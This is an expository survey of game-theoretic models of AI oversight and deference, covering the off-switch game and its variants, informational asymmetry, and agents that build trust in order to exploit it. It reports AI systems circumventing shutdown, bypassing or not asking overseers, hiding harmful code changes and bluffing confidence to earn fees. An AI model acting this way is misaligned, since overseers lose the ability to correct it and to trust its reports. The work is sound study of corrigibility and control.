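The five numbers are enough only if mistakes are unrelated to the size of the stakes, although Wängberg and colleagues present the formula as a complete answer for any beliefs and any pattern of human error. Suppose a good hotel is equally likely to be worth 2 or 18, and the overseer wrongly rejects 40% of the first kind and none of the second. She then rejects 20% of good hotels, and the average value of a good hotel is 10. The formula gives the contribution of good hotels as 0.7 × 0.8 × 10 = 5.6, but the true figure is 0.7 × (0.5 × 0.6 × 2 + 0.5 × 18) = 6.7. The formula therefore undervalues deferring to someone whose mistakes are mostly about small matters.

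Benavoli and colleagues make two other criticisms. First, they find it unrealistic to model a fallible human as someone who tries to minimise her own utility. This mostly concerns interpretation, because the AI's best option depends on how often she errs, not on why. The second criticism, which matters more here, is that the AI in this game is given its probabilities, so it never learns what the overseer wants from her actions.

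### Past choices as a message

The signalling version by Benavoli and colleagues adds this learning. Their later paper, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, illustrates it with an employee of an online shop who handles refund claims. At present she refunds a customer immediately, and an AI might recommend something else, such as having the customer return the product for inspection first. The game has four steps:

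1. Chance determines the employee's type, which consists of how much she values each way of handling the claim and the random errors that will affect her choices.
2. She sends a message, which is a record of her choices between pairs of options. In the basic version she cannot select what goes into it, and each type has only one possible message.
3. The AI uses the record to estimate how much she values each option and how uncertain that estimate is. It then adopts the new option, keeps the current one or defers.
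4. If the AI defers, she makes a final move: she allows the new option, or switches the AI off and keeps the current one.

Standard signalling games end after the third step. In this game, a new override is the employee's final move, and earlier overrides could be part of her message, since each was a choice between an AI's proposal and an alternative.

The message affects how much the AI gains by deferring. As the AI learns more from a fallible overseer's past choices, it has less reason to let her make the next one. Suppose the AI expects the new option to be worth 1 more than the current one, with a standard deviation of 3, and the employee's errors in comparing the two have a standard deviation of 4. Under the paper's formula, deferring is worth 1.28, more than the 1 the AI expects from adopting the new option without asking, so it defers. If a longer record reduces the AI's standard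 deviation to 1 and leaves its estimate unchanged, deferring is worth only 0.69, so the AI adopts the new option without asking.

Benavoli and colleagues prove the general result that deferring is always at least as good as any other option if the overseer makes no mistakes. If she does make mistakes, an AI that is certain of her preferences never defers, and an uncertain one defers only when it gains more from her information than it loses from her errors.

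Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in which an AI learned from 30 error-prone choices. An AI that kept only a single best estimate of the person's preferences never deferred. Three methods that tracked uncertainty led to fairly similar decisions, even though some were much cruder than others. The researchers conclude that developers should not build such systems on models that produce only point predictions.

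### Honest messages and costly ones

When the overseer can choose her message, she does best by reporting her preferences truthfully. The AI will use whatever it learns to benefit her, so misleading it would only harm her. In Weitzner's treasury department, by contrast, workers and their manager wanted different things.

Benavoli and colleagues mention one exception. If the overseer already knows which option her error-prone judgement will favour, she may want the AI to favour it too, even though it is worse for her. They expect this incentive to disappear over repeated interactions but leave the proof for future work.

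Communication can also take time and effort. The effort behind the record in the second step does not affect the AI's decision, because the overseer has already spent it. But deferring requires one more message. An AI that is certain of her preferences will then never defer, even to a perfect overseer, because it expects to learn nothing from her answer. An uncertain AI weighs the time and effort against the value of the information. In the hotel example with a 20% error rate, it would ask if the time and effort were worth less than 3.4.

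Benavoli and colleagues advise people not to penalise messages if they want to keep their supervisory role. This advice is hard to follow completely, because an AI that ignored the value of its overseer's time would not serve her preferences.

### Options the overseer cannot rank

Sometimes an overseer can't say which option is better because they are too similar. Benavoli and colleagues model this with a limit of discernibility. If the difference in value is below the limit, the overseer declines to choose. Deferring then has two possible payoffs, each reduced by a small penalty for her indecision. Suppose the AI knows that its option is worth 1 and the current one 0, the limit is 2 and the penalty is 0.5. Deferring leads to either 0.5 or −0.5, so the AI does better by acting. If the difference were above the limit, she would choose correctly and deferring would be as good as acting.

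An AI that is uncertain about the values needs a rule for comparing a pair of payoffs with a single payoff. Under a cautious rule, it defers only if the lower payoff of the pair is at least as good as its other options. Under a permissive rule, it defers if the higher payoff is at least as good as those options.

The other reason is that the overseer's aims conflict. An immediate refund may please the customer but cost the shop more, and the employee may have no fixed way of weighing one against the other. In their first paper, Benavoli and colleagues find much the same results as before when one option is better on every aim. They also find that when neither is, the AI's own options can't be ranked either. They expect that an AI learning several sets of values would be more uncertain and so defer more often, but they don't prove it.

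Their later paper looks at what happens when the overseer has to choose between options she can't rank. She might pick one today and the other next week, which looks like error to the AI. Suppose she can't rank the options in 40% of cases and chooses at random in those, but never makes a mistake in the rest. An AI that assumes she has a single aim would see a wrong choice in about 20% of cases. It would then value deferring to her about the hotel at 4.4 instead of 7, and if it were more confident about the hotel, it might stop deferring altogether. Software that offers only an accept button and an override button forces such choices. So does the usual method of collecting preferences to train language models, in which people have to say which of two answers is better.

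### Neth's two objections

The argument that an AI benefits from deferring to the human resembles the statistician I. J. Good's theorem that free information never makes a decision worse on average. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that real AI systems may not meet the conditions for either result.

Neth's first objection is that an AI may not value learning. Good's theorem assumes that the AI maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule, and Neth questions both. Developers may, for example, want an AI to give extra weight to the worst outcomes, as many people do. In one version of risk-weighted expected utility, the AI starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible gain in utility, multiplied by the square of the probability of doing at least that well.

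Suppose the hotel assistant follows this rule and its overseer has a 30% error rate. If it defers, it has a 9% chance of booking a bad hotel, a 42% chance of booking nothing and a 49% chance of booking a good one. It values this at

−20 + 0.91² × 20 + 0.49² × 10 = −1.0

which is less than the 0 from switching itself off, so it doesn't ask. An AI that maximised expected utility would value deferring at 3.1 and ask. Yet if the cautious assistant somehow heard her accept, it would put the chance of a good hotel at 84.5%, value the booking at about 1.4 and go ahead. It would rather not hear an answer that it would act on, because the answer might be misleading. Neth notes that AI systems that work with ranges of probabilities instead of exact ones can avoid information too.

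In complex cases, a computer can't update exactly by Bayes' rule because the calculations are too demanding. An advanced AI would also have good reason to suspect that its own reasoning sometimes fails. Any such doubt, however small, makes it rational to refuse free information in some situations.

The second objection keeps all of Good's assumptions but drops the assumption that the overseer's answer always reveals her true preferences. The AI might mishear her, or she might be lying, perhaps even to herself. Neth's example is also about booking a hotel, in a setting he takes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The assistant treats every value from −10 to 90 as equally likely, so it is 90% sure that she would like the hotel. Booking without asking has an expected value of 40. If her answer is wrong with probability ε, deferring has an expected value of 40.5 − 41ε, so the assistant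 should book without asking if ε is above about 1.2%.

The override the assistant avoids would have been very informative. With ε at 2%, a rejection would raise the probability that she dislikes the hotel from 10% to 84%. But a good hotel is worth 45 on average and a bad one −5, so booking would still be worth 2.8 after the rejection. The assistant would lose nothing by listening to her, consistent with Good's theorem, because it would book whatever she said. Deferring, unlike listening, would commit it to doing what she says. Neth concludes that an AI can value information about a person's preferences without having any reason to obey that person.

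Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already shown that an AI may bypass an overseer who makes mistakes. Bypassing the overseer can even be right. As *The Veto Variable* (2026) recounts, Milli and colleagues found that an AI acting on a person's inferred preferences can serve her better than one that follows her instructions literally. Neth replies that this is reassuring only if the AI starts with sensible beliefs. The off-switch game was supposed to make AI systems safe without requiring developers to specify human preferences correctly. If deference depends on the AI's initial beliefs about those preferences, developers have to get the beliefs right instead, which may be just as hard.

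Neth doesn't estimate how often deference would fail. He argues that misleading answers are too common to assume that failures are rare, and that a single failure could be serious if the action is irreversible. The 1.2% limit applies to an AI that is confident and sees little to lose. The first hotel assistant, which had more to lose, would tolerate an error rate of up to 46%.

### Costly questions and ambiguous overrides

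The off-switch game belongs to a family of models called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which an AI and a human share a goal that only the human knows. Freedman and Gleave, in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, change some of the game's other assumptions. (An AI is corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down.)

One assumption is that asking questions has no drawbacks. Neth's confident assistant would gain only 0.5 by asking a perfect overseer, so even a brief interruption could outweigh the benefit. Freedman and Gleave describe a household robot that asks permission before picking up each mug, which would be safe but practically useless. A robot that asks less often sometimes acts without giving anyone the chance to object, although it would still stop if told to.

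An override is also ambiguous if the AI could propose something else afterwards. In a one-round game, "switch off" and "don't do this" mean the same thing, but with 99 rounds left, an AI that has just been told to shut down may prefer to wait and propose a different action in the next round. Freedman and Gleave solve this by adding a third response, "wait", which lets the overseer reject one action without shutting the AI down. If she chooses shutdown when "wait" was available, the AI can conclude that none of its other actions is worth proposing either.

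### When the AI's goal is wrong

All of these results assume that the AI and the overseer have the same payoff. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a programming error makes this assumption false. The AI can take a safe action worth 1 to the human, or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. There is a 10% chance that a sign error makes the AI count the loss of 50 as a large gain. An AI with this error takes the risky action whatever the human tells it. The human therefore loses 50 in 5% of cases, which lowers the average payoff by 2.5, more than all the other cases can add to it.

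A shutdown button doesn't help, because the faulty AI treats a shutdown command only as evidence about what the human values. It considers just two possibilities, and it miscalculates that continuing is better than shutting down in both. More evidence can't correct this, because the AI never considers possibilities that its developers left out.

Carey finds that a hard-coded rule to obey shutdown commands works better. The human can then ask for the safe action and shut the AI down if it disobeys, which is worth 0.9 on average. The rule fails if the AI can avoid the situation where the button works. Rewarding the AI for shutting down creates a new problem, because a large enough reward makes even a correctly programmed AI prefer being off. Carey recommends a small, separate shutdown module that developers can verify and the AI has no incentive to remove.

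Benavoli and colleagues propose in their later paper that a shutdown instruction should take absolute priority over any task. They cite experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which some language models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes circumvented a shutdown mechanism to finish their work. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has suggested another approach, which is to build an AI that has no preference between running for a shorter and a longer time. *The Veto Variable* notes that this would require no uncertainty about goals. An AI of either kind would shut down when told to, even if it learned nothing from the command about what the overseer wanted.

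## What changes when the AI knows something the overseer does not

In the off-switch game, an AI can always leave the decision to an overseer who makes no mistakes, because she knows everything the AI knows. But AI systems often know things that their overseers don't. A coding agent may have read every file in a project that its user has only skimmed, and a robot may have sensors in places its operator cannot see. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) changes the game by giving each side information that the other lacks. In this version, the AI sometimes does better by acting without asking, even though the two sides share a goal and the overseer still makes no mistakes.

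### Deleting files on an unknown computer

In their main example, a user wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Her computer is equally likely to run version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant's code is equally likely to be legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. It can run the code, drop it or ask her. Running the code has these payoffs:

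| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Modern code crashes a version 1.0 computer, while legacy code on version 2.0 merely fails. Not running the code is worth 0.

If the assistant always asks, the user learns nothing about the code from being asked. With version 1.0, she expects (3 − 5)/2 = −1 and overrides. With version 2.0, she expects (−1 + 5)/2 = 2 and accepts. The code therefore runs only in the bottom row of the table, and the average over all four cells is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

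The assistant could instead run legacy code immediately and ask only about modern code. Legacy code then contributes 3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0. The user still overrides on version 1.0 and accepts on version 2.0, so modern code contributes 0 and 5. The average payoff is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4, which is the best the two can do without talking to each other. The whole gain comes from legacy code on version 1.0 (the top left cell), which she used to block even though it would have worked. If the assistant never asked, the average would be only 1/2.

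Garber and colleagues describe selective asking as implicit communication. A user who knows the assistant's strategy can infer from the question that the code is modern.

Selective asking also changes what an observer can learn from her answer. When the assistant always asks, she overrides half of the harmful proposals and half of the useful ones (a catch rate and a false-alarm rate of 50%), so an override is no evidence about whether the code would have worked. When the assistant asks only about modern code, she overrides every proposal that would have crashed the computer and none that would have worked, so an override is conclusive evidence that the code was harmful. She follows the same rule in both cases, so an observer can't interpret her record without knowing when the assistant asks.

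### When one side knows everything the other does

Garber and colleagues prove that always asking is still optimal for the AI if its observations are redundant, meaning that they add nothing relevant to what the overseer has observed. The AI's observations are redundant in the original off-switch game. If the overseer's observations are redundant instead, never asking is optimal. In both cases, the better-informed side has to know everything useful that the other side knows, but not the whole truth.

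In the file example, a user who could also see the type of code would allow it in exactly the two good cells, for an average of 2, so the assistant could leave every decision to her. An assistant that could see the version number would also average 2, without asking. Full communication has the same effect as full observation, because the pair can average 2 by always asking if the assistant can tell her the type of code, or by never asking if she can tell it the version number.

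### Why a better-informed overseer may get fewer questions

It would be natural to expect an AI to ask more often as its overseer becomes better informed. A second version of the file example shows that it may ask less. There are now three equally likely versions of the operating system and two equally likely types of code:

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
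| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose the user can see only the first digit of her version number. She overrides on versions 1.0 and 1.1, where the four payoffs average −3/4, and accepts on version 2.0. The assistant does best by asking about both types of code, and the average payoff is 1.

If she can see the full number, she accepts on version 1.1, where the payoffs average +1/2, and still overrides on version 1.0, where they average −2. Both choices are right for code B. Both are wrong for code A, because she would block a run worth +1 and allow one worth −2. The assistant therefore runs code A without asking and asks only about code B. The average payoff rises to 4/3.

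More information never lowers the payoff if both sides play their best strategies. It lets them use the code in combinations of cases they couldn't pick out before, and the best combination may require more questions or fewer.

Giving the AI less information can also make it ask permission less often. The full version of the paper, *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), describes an assistant that fixes bugs for a user who may be a novice or an expert. A novice always benefits. An expert loses 4 if there are few bugs and 1 if there are some, but gains 2 if there are many. An assistant that can tell all three cases apart asks unless there are many bugs, while one that can't tell "some" from "many" asks only when there are few. If the less informed assistant asked every time, an expert would always refuse, and the pair would give up a gain of 2 when there are many bugs to avoid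 a loss of 1 when there are some.

Communication has a similar effect when the channel is narrow. In one of the paper's constructions, the AI can be in any of three situations, two of them rare. If it can't send messages, it always asks. If it has two messages, it asks only in the rare situations, uses the messages to tell the overseer which one it is in, and acts alone in the common one. With three messages, it can describe every situation and goes back to always asking. If each rare situation has a probability of 5%, the share of cases in which it asks falls from 100% to 10% and then returns to 100%. (With the payoffs as printed, always asking ties for best when there are two messages. Raising the smallest positive payoff by half breaks the tie.)

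All of this assumes an overseer who can work out what a question implies. Finding the best pair of strategies is computationally hard in general, so Garber and colleagues also consider an overseer who ignores what the AI's choice to ask might mean. More information can then do actual harm. Suppose a proposal is of type A or type B, which only the AI can see, and one of three conditions holds:

- Under the first condition, the proposal is worth +1 whatever its type.
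- Under the second, type A is worth +2 and type B is worth −3.
- Under the third, both are worth −4.

An overseer who knows exactly which condition holds will refuse under the second, where the average payoff from accepting is −1/2, and her overall average is 1/3. If she knows only whether the third condition holds, she accepts under the first two, where accepting pays +1/4 on average. The AI then drops type B proposals by itself and asks her about type A, which raises her overall average to 1/2. Even an AI acting in her interests would therefore have a reason to show her less. She could have got the same 1/2 with full information by accepting under the second condition, if she had realised that the AI could hold back every type B proposal.

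### Should the AI ask anyway?

Acting without asking maximises the shared payoff in these examples, but Garber and colleagues argue that it could still be harmful, because a payoff function may leave out some of what the person cares about. The AI could then be avoiding her veto to pursue an incomplete goal. They say they don't know how often situations like their examples arise in practice.

One alternative is to make asking a goal in itself. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) gives an AI five separate goals in strict order of priority, with deference to the human first and the task last. If the weights on the goals are far enough apart, the AI waits for the human's decision regardless of what each of them knows or how often the human errs.

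In the first file example, this would mean settling for 1 instead of 7/4 if the assistant could not communicate. But Nayebi's assistant can also send messages, which have to be true, so it could name the type of code and reach 2, provided the user understands the message and has time to read it. Nayebi also proves that an AI that always submits to correction can still do harm on average. He rules this out by assuming that the user switches the AI off whenever she should expect its action to be worse than a shutdown.

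### Play or ask, trust or oversee

An AI that takes hundreds of small steps can't stop at each one. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models a longer interaction. At every step, the AI proposes an action, then chooses either to play, which means going ahead, or to ask. At the same moment, the overseer chooses either to trust or to oversee.

| | Overseer trusts | Overseer oversees |
|---|---|---|
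| AI plays | Proposal goes ahead | Proposal goes ahead |
| AI asks | Proposal goes ahead | Overseer can keep, replace or stop it |

The overseer in this game can override the AI only if the AI chooses to ask rather than play. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to represent settings where forcing an intervention would be impractical or impossible.

Their main theorem is about an AI that switches from asking to playing in one situation, while the overseer's strategy stays the same. If the switch benefits the AI, it cannot make the overseer worse off. This holds under two conditions:

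- The game is a Markov potential game. Whenever either player gains or loses by changing their own strategy, one common function, the potential, changes by exactly the same amount.
- Any part of the overseer's payoff that lies outside the potential does not fall when the AI asks less. Overman and Bayati call this the ask-burden assumption. It excludes an overseer who benefits from questions in some way that the AI's incentives don't reflect.

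Designers can satisfy both conditions by giving the two players the same reward, such as a large penalty for unsafe actions and small ones for asking and overseeing. The theorem is then obvious, because any gain for the AI is also a gain for the overseer. It is less obvious when their rewards differ, but the guarantee weakens quickly. If each player's reward can differ from a common one by up to κ per step, the overseer can lose up to 4κ/(1 − γ) from a switch that benefits the AI, where γ is the discount factor, the weight of the next step relative to the present one. This limit is 40κ when γ is 0.9 and 400κ when it is 0.99.

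The theorem also takes the overseer's strategy as given. If she always trusts the AI, its asking has no effect, and an AI that stops asking saves them both some effort. By the theorem, she is no worse off than before, but she may be much worse off than if she had been overseeing the AI.

Overman and Bayati tested the game without human participants, using one language model as the AI and another as the overseer. They trained both on scenarios in which an assistant uses tools such as email and payment services. In new scenarios, the AI model asked at 99.4% of risky points and the overseer model oversaw at 99.8%. At safe points, the rates were 3.9% and 2.7%. The models learned when to coordinate, but the test didn't show whether an overseer can tell a good proposal from a bad one, because asking and overseeing together always prevented the harm.

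Both players in the Oversight Game have full information. They see the same situation and know each other's rewards, so the overseer learns nothing from the AI's decision to ask, and the AI learns nothing from an override.

### A robot that has seen the broken bracket

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) keeps the four choices and adds private information on both sides. The AI knows the quality of its proposal, and the overseer knows her own preferences.

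Tong's example is a warehouse robot whose operator has no background in robotics. The robot proposes to take an item from a top shelf with a fast, long reach. Its sensors show that a bracket under the shelf has partly collapsed, which the operator can't see from the floor. She can see only what happens afterwards:

| Outcome | Probability if hazardous | Probability if safe | Value to the operator |
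|---|---|---|---|
| Stack topples | 70% | 0% | −1,000 |
| Item dropped | 20% | 0% | −700 |
| Normal pick | 10% | 5% | 0 |
| Faster pick | 0% | 80% | +500 |
| Faster pick, slightly misaligned | 0% | 15% | +200 |

A hazardous retrieval is worth 0.70 × (−1,000) + 0.20 × (−700) = −840 on average, and a safe one is worth 0.80 × 500 + 0.15 × 200 = +430. Neither side can work this out alone, because only the robot knows which column of probabilities applies and only the operator knows the values.

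Before any proposal, the operator puts the chance of a hazard at 30%. The robot assigns a 50% chance that she has the values in the table and a 50% chance that she would want the retrieval to go ahead even with the broken bracket. Asking reduces the payoff to the two of them by 100, and overseeing doesn't reduce it further. When she oversees, she can only accept the retrieval or stop it, and stopping it is worth 0.

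### What a credible ask is worth

An ask is credible if both sides understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard. An operator with the values in the table then knows that the retrieval is worth −840, and she stops it. The robot doesn't know whether she has those values, so it should ask only if the probability that she does is above

b* = cost of asking / (harm avoided − cost of overseeing) = 100/840, or about 0.12

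The probability is 0.5, well above the threshold. Asking about a hazardous retrieval gains 0.5 × 840 − 100 = 320 on average. Since 30% of retrievals are hazardous, the expected gain over never asking is 0.30 × 320 = 96 per proposal.

The threshold doesn't depend on how common hazards are, because the operator learns that there is a hazard when the robot asks. If only 1% of retrievals were hazardous, the expected gain would be 3.2 per proposal, but the robot should still ask whenever it found a hazard.

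### The region of avoidable harm

The result is very different if the operator doesn't treat an ask as evidence. She might not know which situations lead the robot to ask, or the software might not make this clear. Under her prior belief, the retrieval is worth 0.70 × 430 − 0.30 × 840 = +49, so she trusts the robot. She would oversee only if she thought the chance of a hazard was above 430/(430 + 840), or about 0.34. The robot can predict that asking would reduce the payoff by 100 without changing her decision. It therefore goes ahead with the retrieval, and the stack will probably topple.

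Tong finds a region of avoidable harm, where the chance of a hazard is at most 0.34 and the chance that the operator would want to stop a hazardous retrieval is above 0.12. In this region, the robot knows about the danger and the operator would want to stop the retrieval, but a warning isn't worth sending because she would ignore it.

If the chance of a hazard is above 34%, the operator stops the retrieval when the robot asks, even though she draws no conclusion from the ask. The robot then has a reason to warn her. She can therefore do better with a more dangerous robot. An operator with the values in the table expects 49 when the chance of a hazard is 30%, but 0.60 × 430 − 0.40 × 100 = 218 when it is 40%. If she had understood the asks, she could have expected 271 from the safer robot.

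If the robot never asks, the operator never sees an ask that could correct her, like the manager on the ward where no doctor overrides. She could still avoid the harm by reasoning alone, using the intuitive criterion, which Tong doesn't apply. A robot with a safe proposal could never gain by asking, because it would lose 100 and might lose the 430 as well. An operator who receives an unexpected ask should therefore conclude that there is a hazard. This reasoning works only if she knows the robot's goals and is confident that it doesn't ask for other reasons.

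Real systems also ask for other reasons, and this matters more when hazards are rare. Suppose the robot asks about every hazardous retrieval and some safe ones. If the chance of a hazard is 30%, asking still raises the operator's estimate of that chance above 0.34, as long as the robot asks about no more than 84% of safe retrievals. If the chance is 5%, that limit falls to about 10%.

Frequent requests for review also tire people. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who increasingly rubber-stamps a coding agent's requests as they accumulate. Safety was greatest when the agent referred only some of its actions to the reviewer. The paper used real data on the actions but simulated the reviewer.

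### No asks and no overrides

The override log is empty inside the region of avoidable harm, so an engineer cannot safely infer from it that the robot's proposals are good or that the operator is content with them.

The robot learns nothing about her preferences either. Its estimate that she has the values in the table stays at 50% however many retrievals it completes, because she never gets to make a choice that depends on them. Asking her wouldn't help at this stage, because an operator who dreads a toppled stack and one who doesn't mind would both trust the robot at a 30% risk. Her acceptance would therefore have a likelihood ratio of 1.

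If the robot's asks are credible, a single answer reveals which kind of operator she is. When the robot reports a hazard, an operator with the values in the table overrides and the other kind accepts. The robot learns nothing new about the bracket from an override. Neither does an engineer who knows that the robot asks only about hazards, because the ask already revealed the hazard.

### Learning from accidents

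An operator who ignores asks can still learn from what happens on the warehouse floor. Tong assumes the robot's type is permanent, so a hazardous robot keeps proposing hazardous retrievals. She updates her belief that the robot is hazardous after each retrieval and starts to oversee when that belief passes 0.34.

In the warehouse example, she needs only one retrieval. A toppled stack or a dropped item proves that the robot is hazardous, since neither happens with a safe one. Even a normal pick is twice as likely with a hazardous robot, which raises her estimate of the probability that the robot is hazardous from 30% to 46%. Learning this way costs her 840 on average.

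Learning takes longer when both kinds of robot can produce the same outcomes. If each outcome that is possible with one is also possible with the other, Tong proves that

L/η ≤ expected number of retrievals ≤ (L + M)/η

All three quantities are in log odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of a hazard. L is the distance from her initial belief to the threshold. η is how far one outcome moves her belief towards the truth on average, and M is the furthest one outcome can move it.

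Suppose accidents are rarer but worse, so that a retrieval is still worth −840 on average with a hazardous robot and +430 with a safe one. The hazardous robot has an accident in 10% of retrievals and the safe one in 5%. L is then 0.178, η is 0.0207 and M is 0.693, so she can expect to need between about 9 and 42 retrievals to find out about a hazardous robot, and she loses an average of 840 on each. She would lose much less finding out about the first robot, because its danger was more visible.

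### Asking before anyone listens

The robot can also ask in order to build credibility. Tong considers a slow-reacting operator who ignores an ask when it arrives but takes it into account from the next round on. Only a hazardous robot asks, and it asks every time. The first ask incurs a penalty of 100, and the dangerous retrieval still goes ahead. After that, the operator knows that the robot is hazardous, and she stops its retrievals if she has the values in the table.

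This policy is better than never asking when the robot's probability that she has those values is above b*/γ, where γ is the discount factor. With γ at 0.9, the threshold rises from 0.12 for an immediately credible ask to 0.13, because the benefit of each ask comes one round later. At a probability of 0.5, a hazardous robot's policy of asking is worth 2,780 more than never asking, in total discounted value over all future rounds.

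Tong compares this policy only with never asking, and not with waiting for accidents to teach the operator. In the original warehouse example, the first retrieval would teach her enough anyway, so the first ask wastes 100. Asking early is much more useful when accidents are rare, because one ask can replace the 9 to 42 retrievals she would otherwise need. Nor is the policy the best possible. The robot goes on asking an operator who has shown that she doesn't mind the hazard, even though it could stop after her second acceptance. (Her first means nothing, because both kinds of operator trust the robot in that round.)

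These asks are credible because a robot with a safe proposal has no incentive to get the operator to stop it. Every ask costs the same 100, but asks would be credible even if they were free, unlike education in Spence's job market, which is credible because of its cost.

### What shared goals assume away

In Tong's model, the robot is credible when it asks the operator because the two share every gain and loss. The file-deletion examples depend on the same assumption, and the Oversight Game depends on a similar one. These assumptions remove three difficulties.

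The AI never prefers to push through a proposal that the overseer would stop. It may fail to warn her, but only because the warning would be useless.

The AI also counts her time at its true value. If it ignored the 100 she loses each time it asks, it might ask about everything, and she could no longer tell which questions mattered. If it overstated that loss, it would keep quiet about real hazards.

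Finally, when the robot's asks are credible, the operator can take its silence to mean that the retrieval is safe. She has to rely on this inference because she can't override the robot when it plays. If the robot's goals might differ from hers, its silence could mean either that the bracket is sound or that the robot is hiding a fault.

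## What acceptances reveal about an AI that wants to be accepted

Unlike the warehouse robot, an AI can have an interest in acceptance itself. If its developer earns a fee each time a user accepts, or trained it on users' approval, the AI may seek acceptance even when the user would do better to refuse. A long record of acceptances is evidence of such an AI's good intent only if an AI with bad intent would have produced a different record.

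### Five hundred acceptances in a row

A software engineer has accepted 500 consecutive changes from a coding agent. Her manager initially thought there was a 50% chance that the agent was honest, meaning that it pursues the engineer's goals even when it would benefit from pursuing a different one.

If a dishonest agent would have proposed the same harmless changes in all 500 cases, the engineer would have accepted those too. Each acceptance then has a likelihood ratio of 1, as do all 500 together, so the manager should stay at 50%.

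Suppose a dishonest agent puts something harmful into 1% of its changes, and the engineer catches 60% of harmful changes and accepts all harmless ones. She would accept 99.4% of a dishonest agent's changes and 100% of an honest agent's. The likelihood ratio for 500 straight acceptances is 1/0.994⁵⁰⁰, or about 20, which raises the manager's confidence that the agent is honest to 95%. If she catches only 10% of harmful changes, his confidence reaches only 62%. A dishonest agent would also choose the changes she is least likely to catch, so her catch rate for accidental errors may be a poor guide to how often she would catch deliberate harm.

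A recommendation can separate honest agents from dishonest ones if it is costly to imitate. Suppose the best advice is to cancel a paid service that earns the agent's developer money. If an honest agent always says so and a dishonest one does so 20% of the time, one such recommendation has a likelihood ratio of 5 and raises the manager's probability that the agent is honest from 50% to 83%. As in Spence's job market model, the signal works because it costs the dishonest type more, since the honest agent doesn't care about the lost revenue. Later outcomes can also separate the types. A harmful change that the engineer accepted may bring down a server months afterwards, but this is evidence about the agent only if somebody can trace the fault back to the change.

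### Building trust in order to spend it

A dishonest agent may behave well for years because it expects a better opportunity to exploit trust later. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models someone who must decide whether to trust a partner with uncertain motives. Partners become credible by repeatedly giving accurate information or doing useful work, and in some situations they then benefit from betraying the trust they have earned. In Morris's summary of the result in *Political Correctness* (2001), an adviser whose interests oppose the listener's sometimes tells the truth to build her reputation and sometimes lies to exploit it.

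An invented example shows when good behaviour is evidence of honesty. An agent does ten small jobs for a user, who always accepts them, and then offers to do a large one. A dishonest agent can steal something worth 1 to it in a small job or 20 in the large one. The user discovers any theft immediately and never uses the agent again. She gains 10 from the large job if the agent is honest and loses 20 if it is dishonest, so she should accept only if the chance that it is honest is at least two thirds.

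If she starts at 90%, every dishonest agent behaves well in the small jobs, because taking 1 would forfeit the chance of 20. She therefore learns nothing from good behaviour in ten small jobs. She is still at 90% when she accepts the large one, and a dishonest agent then takes the 20.

If she starts at 50%, dishonest agents can't all wait. If they did, she would still be at 50% after ten jobs and would refuse the large one, so a dishonest agent would do better to steal 1 from a small job. In equilibrium, half of the dishonest agents steal during the small jobs, which raises her estimate for the remaining agents to two thirds. She then accepts the large job 5% of the time, so waiting is worth 20 × 0.05 = 1, the same as stealing early. The same clean record is informative here only because she was suspicious enough at the start to make waiting unattractive.

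*Fool Me Once* (Cooper, Hamman and Weber, 2020) reports an experiment in which leaders had private information about an investment that often benefited them more than their followers. Leaders passed up some potentially profitable recommendations to invest in order to remain credible.

### The Confidence Game

Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, model an AI agent that earns a fee whenever a user delegates a task to it, whether or not it succeeds. Delegating is an acceptance of the agent's offer, and doing the task herself is an override. The agent's type has two dimensions:

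- Honesty. An honest agent always reports its true confidence. A strategic agent reports whatever brings in the most fees over the whole game.
- Ability. Each task is either easy or hard for the agent, and an agent of higher ability finds more of its tasks easy.

In each round the agent learns its true chance of success, which is high for an easy task and low for a hard one. It then reports high or low confidence, and the user decides whether to delegate. She learns how the agent performs only if she delegates. If she does the task herself, she succeeds. The main results are for two rounds, and the user considers only the current round when she decides.

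Suppose a completed task is worth r = 10 to the user, doing it herself takes effort worth e = 4, and the agent charges a fee of c = 1. The agent succeeds at 90% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones. Doing a task herself gives the user 10 − 4 = 6, and delegating it gives her 10 × (chance of success) − 1 on average. She should delegate if the chance of success is at least 0.7. Delegating gives her an average of 8 for an easy task and 2 for a hard one.

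Suppose that, on average, agents find 60% of tasks easy. If every strategic agent reports high confidence on every task, a high report can come from an easy task or from a bluff about a hard one. Arghal and colleagues call the odds between these two the trust index. When the user's beliefs about honesty and ability are independent, it is

trust index = mean ability / [(1 − chance of honesty) × (1 − mean ability)]

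which here equals 1.5/(1 − chance of honesty). She needs odds of at least (0.7 − 0.3)/(0.9 − 0.7) = 2, so she delegates on a high report only if she puts the agent's honesty at 0.25 or more. At exactly 0.25, easy tasks produce 60 high reports per 100 tasks and bluffs produce 30. Two thirds of high reports are then sincere, and their average chance of success is ⅔ × 0.9 + ⅓ × 0.3 = 0.7.

The trust index divides the last round into regions:

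- Under distrust, below 0.25 in the example, the user does every task herself whatever the agent reports.
- Under conditional trust, above 0.25, she can delegate on a high report and refuse on a low one. Every strategic agent then reports high.
- Under blind trust, a part of the conditional region, there is also an equilibrium in which she delegates whatever the report. This requires higher ability. With these payoffs, agents must find at least two thirds of tasks easy, and honest agents must not be so common that a low report reliably indicates a hard task.
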